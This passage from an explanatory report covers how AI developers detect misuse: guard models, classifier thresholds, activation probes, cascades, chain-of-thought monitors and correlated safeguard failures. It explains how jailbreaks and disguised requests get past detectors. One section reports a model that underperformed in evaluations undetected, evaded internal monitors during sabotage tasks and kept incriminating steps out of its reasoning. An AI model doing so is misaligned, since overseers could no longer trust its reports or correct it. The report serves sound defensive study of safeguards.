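| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This scoring is harsh because a conversation broke between five and seven rules on average, and the guard failed if it missed any of them. A service that only wants to block bad conversations needs to notice just one broken rule. The drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is still concerning, since real policies contain many exceptions. The guard recovered much of the loss when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant context already sorted. It could evidently understand many of the rules but not work out how they interacted. Checking each rule separately, however, takes many more calls to the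 model.

Even GPT-5.5 sometimes matched a keyword and overlooked who had said it, so it mistook claims the chatbot had only quoted or denied for claims the chatbot endorsed. When judging whether an exception applied, models tended to focus on one phrase that seemed to fit and ignore details that ruled the exception out.

OpenAI reported more encouraging results in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, where both models beat the much larger gpt-5-thinking on an internal test with several policies at once. But according to TechInformed, OpenAI also acknowledged that large classifiers trained on labelled examples can do better on some complex risks, and that reasoning may take too much time and compute to run on everything. This helps explain why a company screening for one well-defined danger, such as chemical weapons, would still train a classifier specifically for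 it.

In 2026, most new development has gone into guards that take a policy as input. For example, *SingGuard* (2026) introduced a guard for text and images that must base its verdict on whichever rules are active. Fixed-category guards remain in use, but the model menu on Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page lists nothing newer than Llama Guard 4.

### Where to put the threshold

Every classifier needs a rule for turning its output into an action. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which the operator can treat as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose one). *RealGuard* (2026) compared the settings using F1, a score that falls both when a classifier misses harmful content and when it raises false alarms. For the largest version of Qwen3Guard, switching from strict to loose raised F1 from 76.46 to 83.72 on one task and lowered it from 81.27 to 79.06 on another. *OpenGuardrails*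 (2025) offers finer control, with a threshold from 0 to 1 that the operator can change for each request.

Sharma and colleagues first decided how many false positives they could accept, then tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers. They kept the combination that caught the most attacks within those limits. On one collection of real multi-turn conversations, for example, the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point to the false positive rate. A looser limit would have produced a higher detection rate.

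In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories of use that it trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing or debugging malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block, until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
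| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Ordinary debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The safety margin in a classifier's threshold falls mostly on low-risk requests. A classifier might score a request for ransomware at 0.95, a request for an exploit at 0.7, a scan of a public server at 0.4 and ordinary debugging at 0.05. A threshold of 0.6 would block the first two, but it would miss a request for an exploit worded so vaguely that it scores only 0.45. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would stop that request, but would also stop people from scanning their own servers. The safety margin is the band between 0.35 and 0.6.

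The margin also extends into benign use, where Anthropic says any blocks are likely to be false positives. For example, a request to study malware, which is benign, may contain the same code as a request to debug it, which is prohibited.

The boundary between the two dual-use categories also depends on what other companies release. Once several widely available models can find a certain kind of flaw, help searching for it gives an attacker little they couldn't get elsewhere, so such searches move into the lower-risk category. A classifier could therefore become too strict even if neither it nor its users change. It may also be hard to tell from a request to inspect code how difficult its flaws will be to find.

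### Why most alarms can be false

In the earlier example of two thresholds, one request in 100 was harmful, and most blocked requests were harmless. The imbalance can be far greater when harmful requests are rarer. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 10 are harmful, and its detector catches 9 of the 10 with a false positive rate of 0.05%. That rate is close to the share of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged, but the other numbers are invented.

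The detector wrongly flags 0.05% of 999,990 harmless exchanges, or about 500. Adding the 9 correct flags gives 509 in all, and 9 out of 509 is about 1.8%. More generally, if b is the share of exchanges that are harmful, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

The result depends heavily on b, which the developer does not control and may not know. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, the same detector would catch 900 of them and raise about 500 false alarms, so about 64% of its flags would be correct. In a red-team exercise, nearly every exchange is an attack, so nearly every flag is correct. A detector can therefore look very precise in testing even if most of its flags in ordinary use are false alarms.

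For automatic blocking, 1.8% may be good enough. Roughly one harmless exchange in 2,000 is interrupted, and the user may lose little if a weaker model answers instead. A company could reasonably accept those interruptions to stop nine attempts at something catastrophic. Blocking would be harder to justify if the harm were milder or if the same people got all the false alarms. The chemistry users in Anthropic's 2025 test had about one conversation in 29 blocked, in addition to the model's own refusals.

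Human review takes more time because somebody has to read each flag. At five minutes each, 509 flags take about 42 hours, which a small team can manage. A service with a hundred times the traffic would need more than 4,000 hours to find 900 harmful exchanges. Reviewers who see about fifty harmless conversations for every harmful one may also start to dismiss flags too quickly. A single flag is poor grounds for closing an account, since with these numbers the user is innocent about 98% of the time.

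A second check can make the reviewers' task much easier. If it clears 98% of the false alarms and keeps 8 of the 9 correct flags, reviewers get 18 cases, 8 of them harmful, but the system misses one more attack. Anthropic has also suggested looking more closely at users who set off the classifiers repeatedly. This helps less than it would if false alarms fell at random, because some innocent people set them off repeatedly. A toxicologist, for example, may trigger the same classifier every day, so reviewers still need to know something about the user's work.

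Neither measure does anything about the tenth harmful exchange, which is among the 999,491 that the detector never flagged.

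## How detectors read the model's own activations and reasoning

Anthropic's 2025 output classifier read each reply without the request that led to it. The reply "Yes, but use twice as much of the second one and leave it overnight" could come from a conversation about bread dough or one about a nerve agent. The input classifier, in turn, did not read the reply. Cunningham and colleagues found in further testing that attackers could exploit both gaps.

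These attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack that weakens the model even less.

### Reading both sides of the exchange

To close the gaps, the researchers replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first reads the request alone, then judges each new batch of tokens the model writes in the context of the whole conversation. It stores its earlier computations so it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for every batch. The researchers' existing input classifier worked well as an exchange classifier without special training.

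Red-teamers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, or about 0.019 and 0.009 per thousand. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes this as cutting successful attempts by more than half. But two jailbreaks are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If discoveries occur at random, the new system's true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.001 and 0.032 per thousand, a range that includes the old system's rate. The better argument for the exchange classifier may be that it has all the information the two old classifiers had between them.

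It also cost 50% more to run, because a larger model now had to read the replies as well as the requests.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

The researchers reduced this cost with a cascade, in which a cheap first stage screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more expensive second stage. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages per exchange, and e is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates, then

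average cost = c₁ + e · c₂.

Both stages of Anthropic's first cascade were language models. The first was about a third of the size of the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half as much. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, so any large further saving had to come from that stage.

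With a probe, the first stage needs almost no extra compute, because the probe reuses activations the main model has already produced. In the final system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The average compute is then roughly 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units, about an eighth of what the first cascade used, which agrees with the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

| System | Compute cost, old system = 100 | Production traffic refused |
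|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Cascading accounts for only part of that reduction, because a newer second-stage model and better engineering had already cut compute to about a third before the researchers added a first stage. Anthropic puts the final overhead at roughly 1% of the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

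The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service. Anthropic's summary describes this as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%, but the 0.38% was the increase in refusals on sampled conversations. When the researchers rebuilt the old system and measured it on production traffic, it refused 0.073%, so the comparable drop is just under a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones, and its clearest advantage is that it uses less compute.

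The cost formula doesn't account for harmful exchanges that the first stage misses, which never reach the second. If the first stage escalates 95 of 100 harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches about 86. Even a perfect second stage would catch only 95.

Developers therefore set the first threshold low. A false alarm at the first stage uses some compute but does not interrupt the user, and Anthropic compares the escalation to referring a query to a manager. Cunningham and colleagues chose a first-stage threshold that flagged the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming. Their probe also keeps scoring while the model writes, so an exchange that starts harmlessly can be escalated partway through the answer. An attack unlike those used to set the threshold may still score too low throughout to be escalated.

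### How the probe scores each token

The probe in this system is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a₁ to aₙ are the activations at token t, w₁ to wₙ the weights, and b a constant, then

zₜ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ)).

The second line turns the raw score z, called a logit, into an estimated probability of harm. A logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of 3 means about 95%. The probe worked best when it read activations from every layer of the model. The researchers estimate that even this version needs only about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

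Individual tokens can produce misleading scores, so during training the researchers averaged the logits over a window of 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 12, the average is −3, or a probability of about 5%, so the spike has little effect. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives the most recent tokens the most weight, which requires storing only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

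Smoothing trades off two errors that *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) identifies as specific to classifiers that judge a reply while the model is writing it. They can stop a reply that would have stayed harmless, or stop a harmful one after the user has already seen the harmful part. Smoothing makes the first error less likely, but it can delay stopping a reply that has become harmful.

Training creates another difficulty because each exchange has only one label. Imagine two replies that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns to making a weapon. Ordinary training would tell the probe that the shared paragraph is harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and so push its estimate there towards 50%. The researchers avoided this by making some tokens count more than others. If mₜ is the smoothed logit at token t, the token's weight in training is

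e^(mₜ) / (the sum of e^(m) over all tokens in the exchange).

For three tokens with smoothed logits of −3, −3 and 3, the weights are about 0.25%, 0.25% and 99.5%. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for rating the harmless opening of an exchange labelled harmful as harmless. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the weight falls on the most confident false alarm, which is the one that would have interrupted the user. In the researchers' tests, this method worked better than the running maximum that Anthropic used in 2025.

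### Why a probe and a classifier work well together

When the probe escalates an exchange, the final system does not simply accept the external classifier's verdict. It combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 · probe logit + 0.45 · classifier logit.

Strong evidence from either the probe or the classifier can outweigh weaker evidence from the other. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.2, or a probability of about 77%. If the classifier instead gives −4, which is stronger evidence that the exchange is harmless, the result falls to −0.15, or about 46%.

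Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe combined with an external classifier on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. The probe alone stopped nearly as many attacks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together did much better than either. Combining two external classifiers helped less because they ranked the exchanges more similarly, so each could correct fewer of the other's mistakes.

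Anthropic suggests that probes are also harder to fool, because manipulating a model's internal state is harder than manipulating its final output. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) similarly argues that an attack may get past a filter that reads the text but still has to move the model's internal state towards a harmful answer. These arguments are plausible, but the test on 7,000 exchanges supports them only modestly, because the attacks were fixed in advance and the researchers cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so it may add to the trouble chemists and biologists already have with such requests.

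### Google's probes and very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes that detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the input, at one layer near the middle of the model. The main difficulty was text much longer than 20,000 tokens. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that were mostly ordinary code and could run to about a million tokens.

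A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage barely changes the result. If 100 tokens score 5 and 899,900 score −1, the average is almost −1. Using the highest-scoring token instead avoids this, but any one of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a long harmless prompt can then raise a false alarm. One probe of this type caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

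The researchers settled on a compromise, a probe that takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The probe learns which tokens should count most. The table compares this probe with some of the alternatives. The last column covers short attacks that another model had rewritten to make them harder to detect.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
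|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% |
| Probe with ten-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% |

Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. None of the methods in the table did well on the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. This weakens the general claim that a model's internal state is hard to manipulate, but it does not refute Anthropic's results, which concern a different subject. Requests for cyberattacks look much more like legitimate work than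 requests for chemical weapons do.

Google's cascade passes prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and has Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the rest. Sending Flash about 8% of the prompts produced a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. The error measure gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, so a detector can score well on it and still miss many attacks.

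Google has since put probes into production for Gemini. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company added activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse when it launched GPT-5.6.

### A guard built into an open model

*PGuard* (2026) describes a more elaborate detector that Alibaba built for its open-weight Qwen models. It learns which layers to read and how much weight to give each one at every token. Two of its three versions also carry information forward from earlier tokens. In tests on a 122-billion-parameter model, the third version and one of those two slowed the model's output by 0.82% to 2.26%. Running a large guard model alongside the main one instead could multiply the serving cost by as much as 2.7.

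PGuard's best F1 score on requests was 0.836, compared with 0.834 for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. On replies, it scored 0.860, compared with 0.881 for the best external guard. The detector therefore lost little accuracy in exchange for a large saving, at least on these public tests.

Of the harmful replies that PGuard caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of their length. This may not be strong evidence that it can stop harm early. *HaloGuard 2.0* notes that nearly every harmful reply in typical test collections is harmful from its first token, so a guard can do well by judging the request and ignoring the reply.

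False alarms are a bigger concern. PGuard's versions flagged 7% to 10% of requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, which the researchers treated as harmless. Anthropic set its experimental classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PGuard, which covers 29 categories of risk, while Anthropic's classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of PGuard's flags may also have been correct. Still, an operator who wanted to block every flagged request would probably need to raise the thresholds or add a second check.

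Alibaba tested using an external guard as a second check on whatever PGuard flagged. On ordinary instructions, this reduced the share of replies blocked from 0.215% to 0.056%. On a separate set of jailbreaks, it raised the overall score from 95.16 to 96.72. All of that gain came from removing false alarms, since the external guard never received the attacks PGuard had missed.

### Why a new model needs a new probe

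Each weight in a probe applies to one activation in one model. In another model, the activation in the same position may represent something unrelated, or that position may not exist. Developers therefore have to collect activations from the new model, retrain the probe and set a new threshold.

For PGuard, Alibaba used the same training recipe on several Qwen models, but it had to choose the layers and train the detector separately for each model. The layers used differed between models, and each detector had its own thresholds. Anthropic likewise ran its experiments with a probe for Claude Sonnet 4, but its production system for guarding Sonnet 4.5 uses activations from Sonnet 4.5.

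An external classifier reads only text, so a developer can attach it to a new model without retraining the classifier. The developer still has to check the threshold, because the new model may write differently or attract different users.

### Reading the reasoning

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector that uses only the activations from the model's first pass over the prompt. It still worked on a small reasoning model, but the researchers acknowledge that it would miss a request whose harmful meaning becomes clear only after a long chain of deductions. A monitor that reads the chain of thought could catch such a request.

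The monitor is usually another language model or a trained classifier. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) gave a language model 100 labelled examples, then a harmful question and another model's reasoning about it, and asked it to predict whether the final answer would help the user at all. A reliable prediction would let a service stop a harmful answer before the user saw the first word, which an output classifier cannot do.

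Reasoning can also reveal the purpose of an action that looks ordinary. An AI agent might transfer money in a way that no output filter would flag. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the example of an agent that reasons, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", which shows that the instruction came from a page the agent had read and not from the user. The paper argues that monitoring reasoning could catch some misbehaviour that monitoring actions alone would miss.

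A model's reasoning may contain dangerous information that its final answer leaves out. *ReasoningShield* (2025) found that existing moderation tools had F1 scores up to 35.2% lower on reasoning than on answers. Its own models, trained on reasoning with step-by-step labels, reached 91.8% on the researchers' test. Reasoning is difficult to moderate because a model may describe a harmful act to explain why it should refuse, and a monitor has to distinguish that from a plan to help.

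These monitors also take more compute than probes, because another model has to read the text, which may be very long. OpenAI now monitors all tool use by Astra's customers for signs that the model is acting against its instructions, and its *Safety overview* (2026) says that this takes significant compute.

### Whether the reasoning remains readable

All of this assumes that the model writes down the reasoning that matters. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring, and the monitor can fail if any one of them is not met. One condition is that the model produces a chain of thought and needs it for complex problems. If a model can do the same work in its activations, it can leave the incriminating steps out of the text.

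In spring 2026, OpenAI introduced a test called CoT-Control and found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, which was fairly reassuring. But by September, OpenAI had reported that Astra could control its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast, a news site, gives the controllability scores as 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

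According to system card passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI tested how readable Astra's reasoning was with and without pressure to evade monitors. Under that pressure, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and infers from this that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

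That interpretation fits the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model may have to reason in writing when a task is hard enough. But that threshold is likely to rise as models improve. They may be able to do more of the reasoning without writing it down, so some tasks that can be monitored today may not be next year.

These tests mainly concern misconduct by the model, so they are only indirect evidence about misuse by customers. A person who asks for malware may not ask the model to disguise its reasoning, and in that case the monitor may work quite well. But a model that can control its reasoning on instruction might also do so for an attacker, so the rise in controllability is a bad sign for misuse detection too.

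Design changes could make the problem worse. OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written tokens. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts said their main worry was that other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

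Outsiders have little chance to check how readable the reasoning remains. OpenAI gives customers only summaries of it (*Beyond Training*, 2026), so a business that builds on GPT-5.5 cannot run its own monitor on the full text. The summaries may omit evidence of misuse.

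## How protection changes when the model or a layer changes

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model complies with the request and the detectors miss the exchange. The chance of both is

P(harmful answer) = P(model complies) × P(detectors miss, given that the model complied).

Suppose a model complies with 10% of attacks, and its detectors miss 5% of all attacks. If the failures are independent, 10% × 5% = 0.5% of attacks succeed. But the attacks the model complies with may be unusually hard to detect. If the detectors miss 30% of those, 3% of attacks succeed, six times as many. The table shows what happens to 1,000 attacks in each case.

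| | Independent: caught | Independent: missed | Shared failures: caught | Shared failures: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model complies | 95 | 5 | 70 | 30 |
| Model refuses | 855 | 45 | 880 | 20 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 950 | 50 |

In both cases the model complies with 100 attacks and the detectors miss 50. Someone who tested the model and the detectors separately would get the same results for both systems and could not tell which was safer.

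Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, express the overlap as a correlation. If two safeguards fail at rates p and q, and r is the correlation between their failures on the same inputs, then

P(both fail) = pq + r · √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

If the model fails on 10% of attacks and the detectors miss 5%, a correlation of about 0.38 between their failures raises the share of attacks that get past both from 0.5% to 3%. The detectors still stop 70 of every 100 attacks that fool the model, so correlated layers are worth having, but they protect less than multiplying the two failure rates suggests.

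### Why safeguards fail together

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, recommend several layers of safeguards and compare them to the engines of a plane that can still land after one fails. Safeguards can fail from a shared cause, though, and a second one then adds less protection, just as a second engine does when both run on the same contaminated fuel.

A model and its classifier may have the same gaps in their training data. If neither the model's safety training nor the classifier's examples cover a particular language, both may fail on requests in that language. The two may also share a base model. Google's cascade for Gemini 2.5 Flash uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, so a request that the model misclassifies as harmless could get past both that stage and the model's own refusal training. Buying a classifier from another company may help, but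 it does not guarantee independent errors. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes that researchers have measured correlated errors between language models from different vendors.

Safeguards that have nothing in common can still fail together, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of easy attacks and 19% of hard ones, and half of all attacks are hard. Each misses 10% overall, so if their misses were fully independent, 1% of attacks would get past both. If their misses are independent only within each group, 0.01% of easy attacks and 3.61% of hard ones get past both, or about 1.8% overall. Eckhardt and Lee made this argument about software decades ago, and Knight and Leveson found that independently written versions of a program did not fail independently in practice.

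Difficulty also seems to explain much of the overlap in failures that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured. They tested seven safeguards, including a guard model, two probes and simple text filters, on two small open models. An automated attacker that knew about each safeguard tried to get past it with 100 harmful requests. The guard model blocked almost everything. On the main test model, the other six safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, with pairwise correlations between 0.49 and 0.65.

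The safeguards' apparent common weakness may partly reflect which requests succeed against the model itself. When the researchers repeated the attack on the same model with no safeguards, much the same requests succeeded each time, with an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model reduced the average correlation between the six safeguards by 71%. On the other model, which refused far more, the adjustment reduced it by only 34%. The researchers had expected the safeguards to share a weakness because they all surrounded the same model. Their results are consistent with that explanation but don't require it.

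They then attacked the safeguards in combination. Without the guard model, the other six let through 57% of attacks on the main test model, compared with the 47% predicted from the separate tests. The best of the six let through 65% by itself, so adding the other five lowered the rate by 8 percentage points instead of the predicted 18. All seven safeguards together also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused.

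The models were small and old, and every attack was a single message, so these percentages probably don't apply to Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic's work also suggests that choosing layers well can reduce the overlap, since its probe and external classifier corrected many of each other's mistakes.

Anthropic's 2025 comparison of defenses gives a rough idea of the conditional miss rate in a system closer to a commercial one. If we treat its defenses as successive layers, the input classifier missed about one in seven of the attacks that worked on the model, and the output classifier missed about one in four of those that remained. We can't tell whether the output classifier did worse on these attacks than on average without its miss rate on all the prompts.

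### What a new model changes

Replacing the model can alter both parts of the formula, even if the developer leaves the external classifiers alone and correctly retrains the probe.

Refusal habits have the most obvious effect on protection, but a model that refuses more does not always make the system safer. Suppose 100 attacks fool the old model and the detectors catch 70 of them, so 30 harmful answers get through. A new model then refuses 50 of the 100 attacks, all of which the detectors were already catching. The same 30 harmful answers still get through. The unchanged detectors now miss 30 of the 50 attacks that fool the model, so their miss rate has risen from 30% to 60%.

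Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar overlap. On the model that refused more, one of the probes blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. Judging the probe by its 64% block rate alone would greatly overestimate the protection it added. Another safeguard had the model answer several altered copies of each request and followed the majority. On identical prompts, it cut attack success from 76% to 54% on one model but had no clear benefit on the other.

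A new model can also be more resistant than its predecessor on one subject while staying vulnerable on others. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested xAI's Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 with known attacks that experts had combined. They counted a jailbreak as universal within a subject if it succeeded more than 75% of the time. In biology, ten jailbreaks met this standard for Grok 4.3 and none did for Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, including chemistry and cybersecurity, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. Outside testers can't easily tell whether such a change comes from the model's training or from the safeguards around it.

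A change in a model's writing style can affect any detector that reads its output. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's written reasoning was somewhat denser than that of earlier models and contained more jargon. A monitor trained on plainer reasoning might misclassify it, even if the new model refused the same requests as the old one.

A more capable model may also understand disguised text that a weaker classifier, such as one built from a small model, cannot read. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several disguises that defeated the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A classifier that cannot decode a request can still block it if it treats unreadable text as suspicious. In the study, Anthropic's deployed classifier blocked most of the disguises nearly every time, but a few complicated ones got past it in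 more than half of cases.

A more capable model can do more harm when the detectors miss a harmful request. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. If the detectors missed the same share of requests for both models, an attacker would get about ten times as many working exploits from Mythos 5. To keep the number of exploits the same, the developer would have to cut the miss rate to about a tenth of the rate for Opus 4.8.

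This is roughly the problem Anthropic had with Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The new model was better at cyber tasks, and without its deployment safeguards it also handled plain harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because of the increased cyber capability, but it also loosened the classifiers to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Despite the wider margin, Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, presumably because the classifiers had improved.

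### How useful a jailbroken model is

The formula counts harmful answers but not how good they are. A jailbreak can make a model less accurate, for instance because the model has to work through a long and confusing prompt before it reaches the question. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss as

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy.

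A model that normally gets 80% of questions right and gets 60% right when jailbroken has therefore paid a tax of 25%.

Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, so the researchers made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models. This made any loss of accuracy, or "tax", easy to measure. The tax varied greatly between the eight types of attack. Some barely reduced accuracy, while one removed up to 92% of a model's accuracy in maths. Larger models did not generally lose less, and the tax was similarly high for most attacks across versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

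Zhu and colleagues, at Anthropic, found that the jailbreak tax had largely disappeared in their strongest model, so developers can't count on it as an extra layer of protection for newer models. They tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five sets of harmless science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost only 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

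The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Nikolić and colleagues found their largest losses in maths, while Zhu and colleagues tested mainly biology. The earlier study, by Nikolić and colleagues, also included attacks in which another model repeatedly rewrote the prompt, and these caused some of the largest losses. Zhu and colleagues applied fixed templates to each question. They also reported the best result from ten ways of asking for the answer, since a determined attacker would look for the one that worked best. The newer models probably account for much of the difference in results, but because the attacks and subjects also differed, it is hard to say how much.

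The drop in performance that jailbreaks cause may still offer some protection on difficult tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that the average loss across all the models was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a long task with tools, some of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. But one automated attack got past the deployed classifiers almost every time and lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy on the science questions by only 2%.

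Most of the other jailbreaks would not have got past Anthropic's current classifiers, and harmless questions are an imperfect substitute for dangerous ones. Still, Zhu and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks reducing a model's abilities when they argue that it is safe to release. An attacker needs only one jailbreak that gets through and leaves those abilities intact.

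### What fallback protects against

Fallback adds another source of harmful answers, because a blocked request goes to a second model. The total becomes

P(harmful answer) = P(main model complies and detectors miss) + P(detectors block) × P(fallback model gives a harmful answer, given the block).

In the independent example, the detectors block 950 of 1,000 attacks, and the main model gives 5 harmful answers. If the fallback model complied with 10% of the blocked attacks, it would give another 95. Fallback can therefore produce a much larger number of harmful answers than stopping the exchange. Fallback protects people by limiting how much help those answers provide, and the fallback model usually has safeguards of its own.

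Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 so consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests that its performance dropped to about Opus 4.8's level. The drop is larger on tasks where the two models' performance differs more. The table compares Mythos 5 with its safeguards off to Opus 4.8.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: share of the steps towards a full exploit | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw and gained at least some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
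| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Fallback removes much of the underlying model's advantage in building exploits. It makes little difference to reproducing known flaws, because Opus 4.8 is already good at that.

Fallback may also come too late to remove all of Fable 5's advantage. On ExploitBench, Fable 5 averaged 27 turns before a flag. If Opus 4.8 takes over after that many turns, it may start from a better position than it could have reached alone.

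The effect on ordinary users is much smaller. The reported average is fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average includes many people who never ask about security or biology.

Whether fallback is on can also change a test result. Opus 4.8 completed 57% of the tasks under Anthropic's automated attacks, while Fable 5 completed only 5%. If Opus 4.8 had answered every request blocked on Fable 5 and those answers had counted, the two figures should have been much closer. Most likely, the test either left blocked requests unanswered, as Anthropic's API does by default, or counted only the work Fable 5 did itself.

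The protection also changes when Anthropic releases a new Opus model. The company designed its apps to fall back to the most recent Opus after a block, so each more capable Opus increases the help available at that point, even if Fable's classifiers stay the same.

### Whether smarter models are harder to jailbreak

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published on December 1, 2025, Davies (2025) presented evidence on whether smarter models are better at recognising attacks. The evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. It had run a competition with the security company Gray Swan in which people attacked models in many different situations. Davies compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

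More capable models tended to resist slightly better, but the relationship was weak. In a straight-line fit, differences in GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31). Davies did not say how many models the comparison covered, so it is hard to judge how precise this figure is. He also called GPQA a flawed measure of capability.

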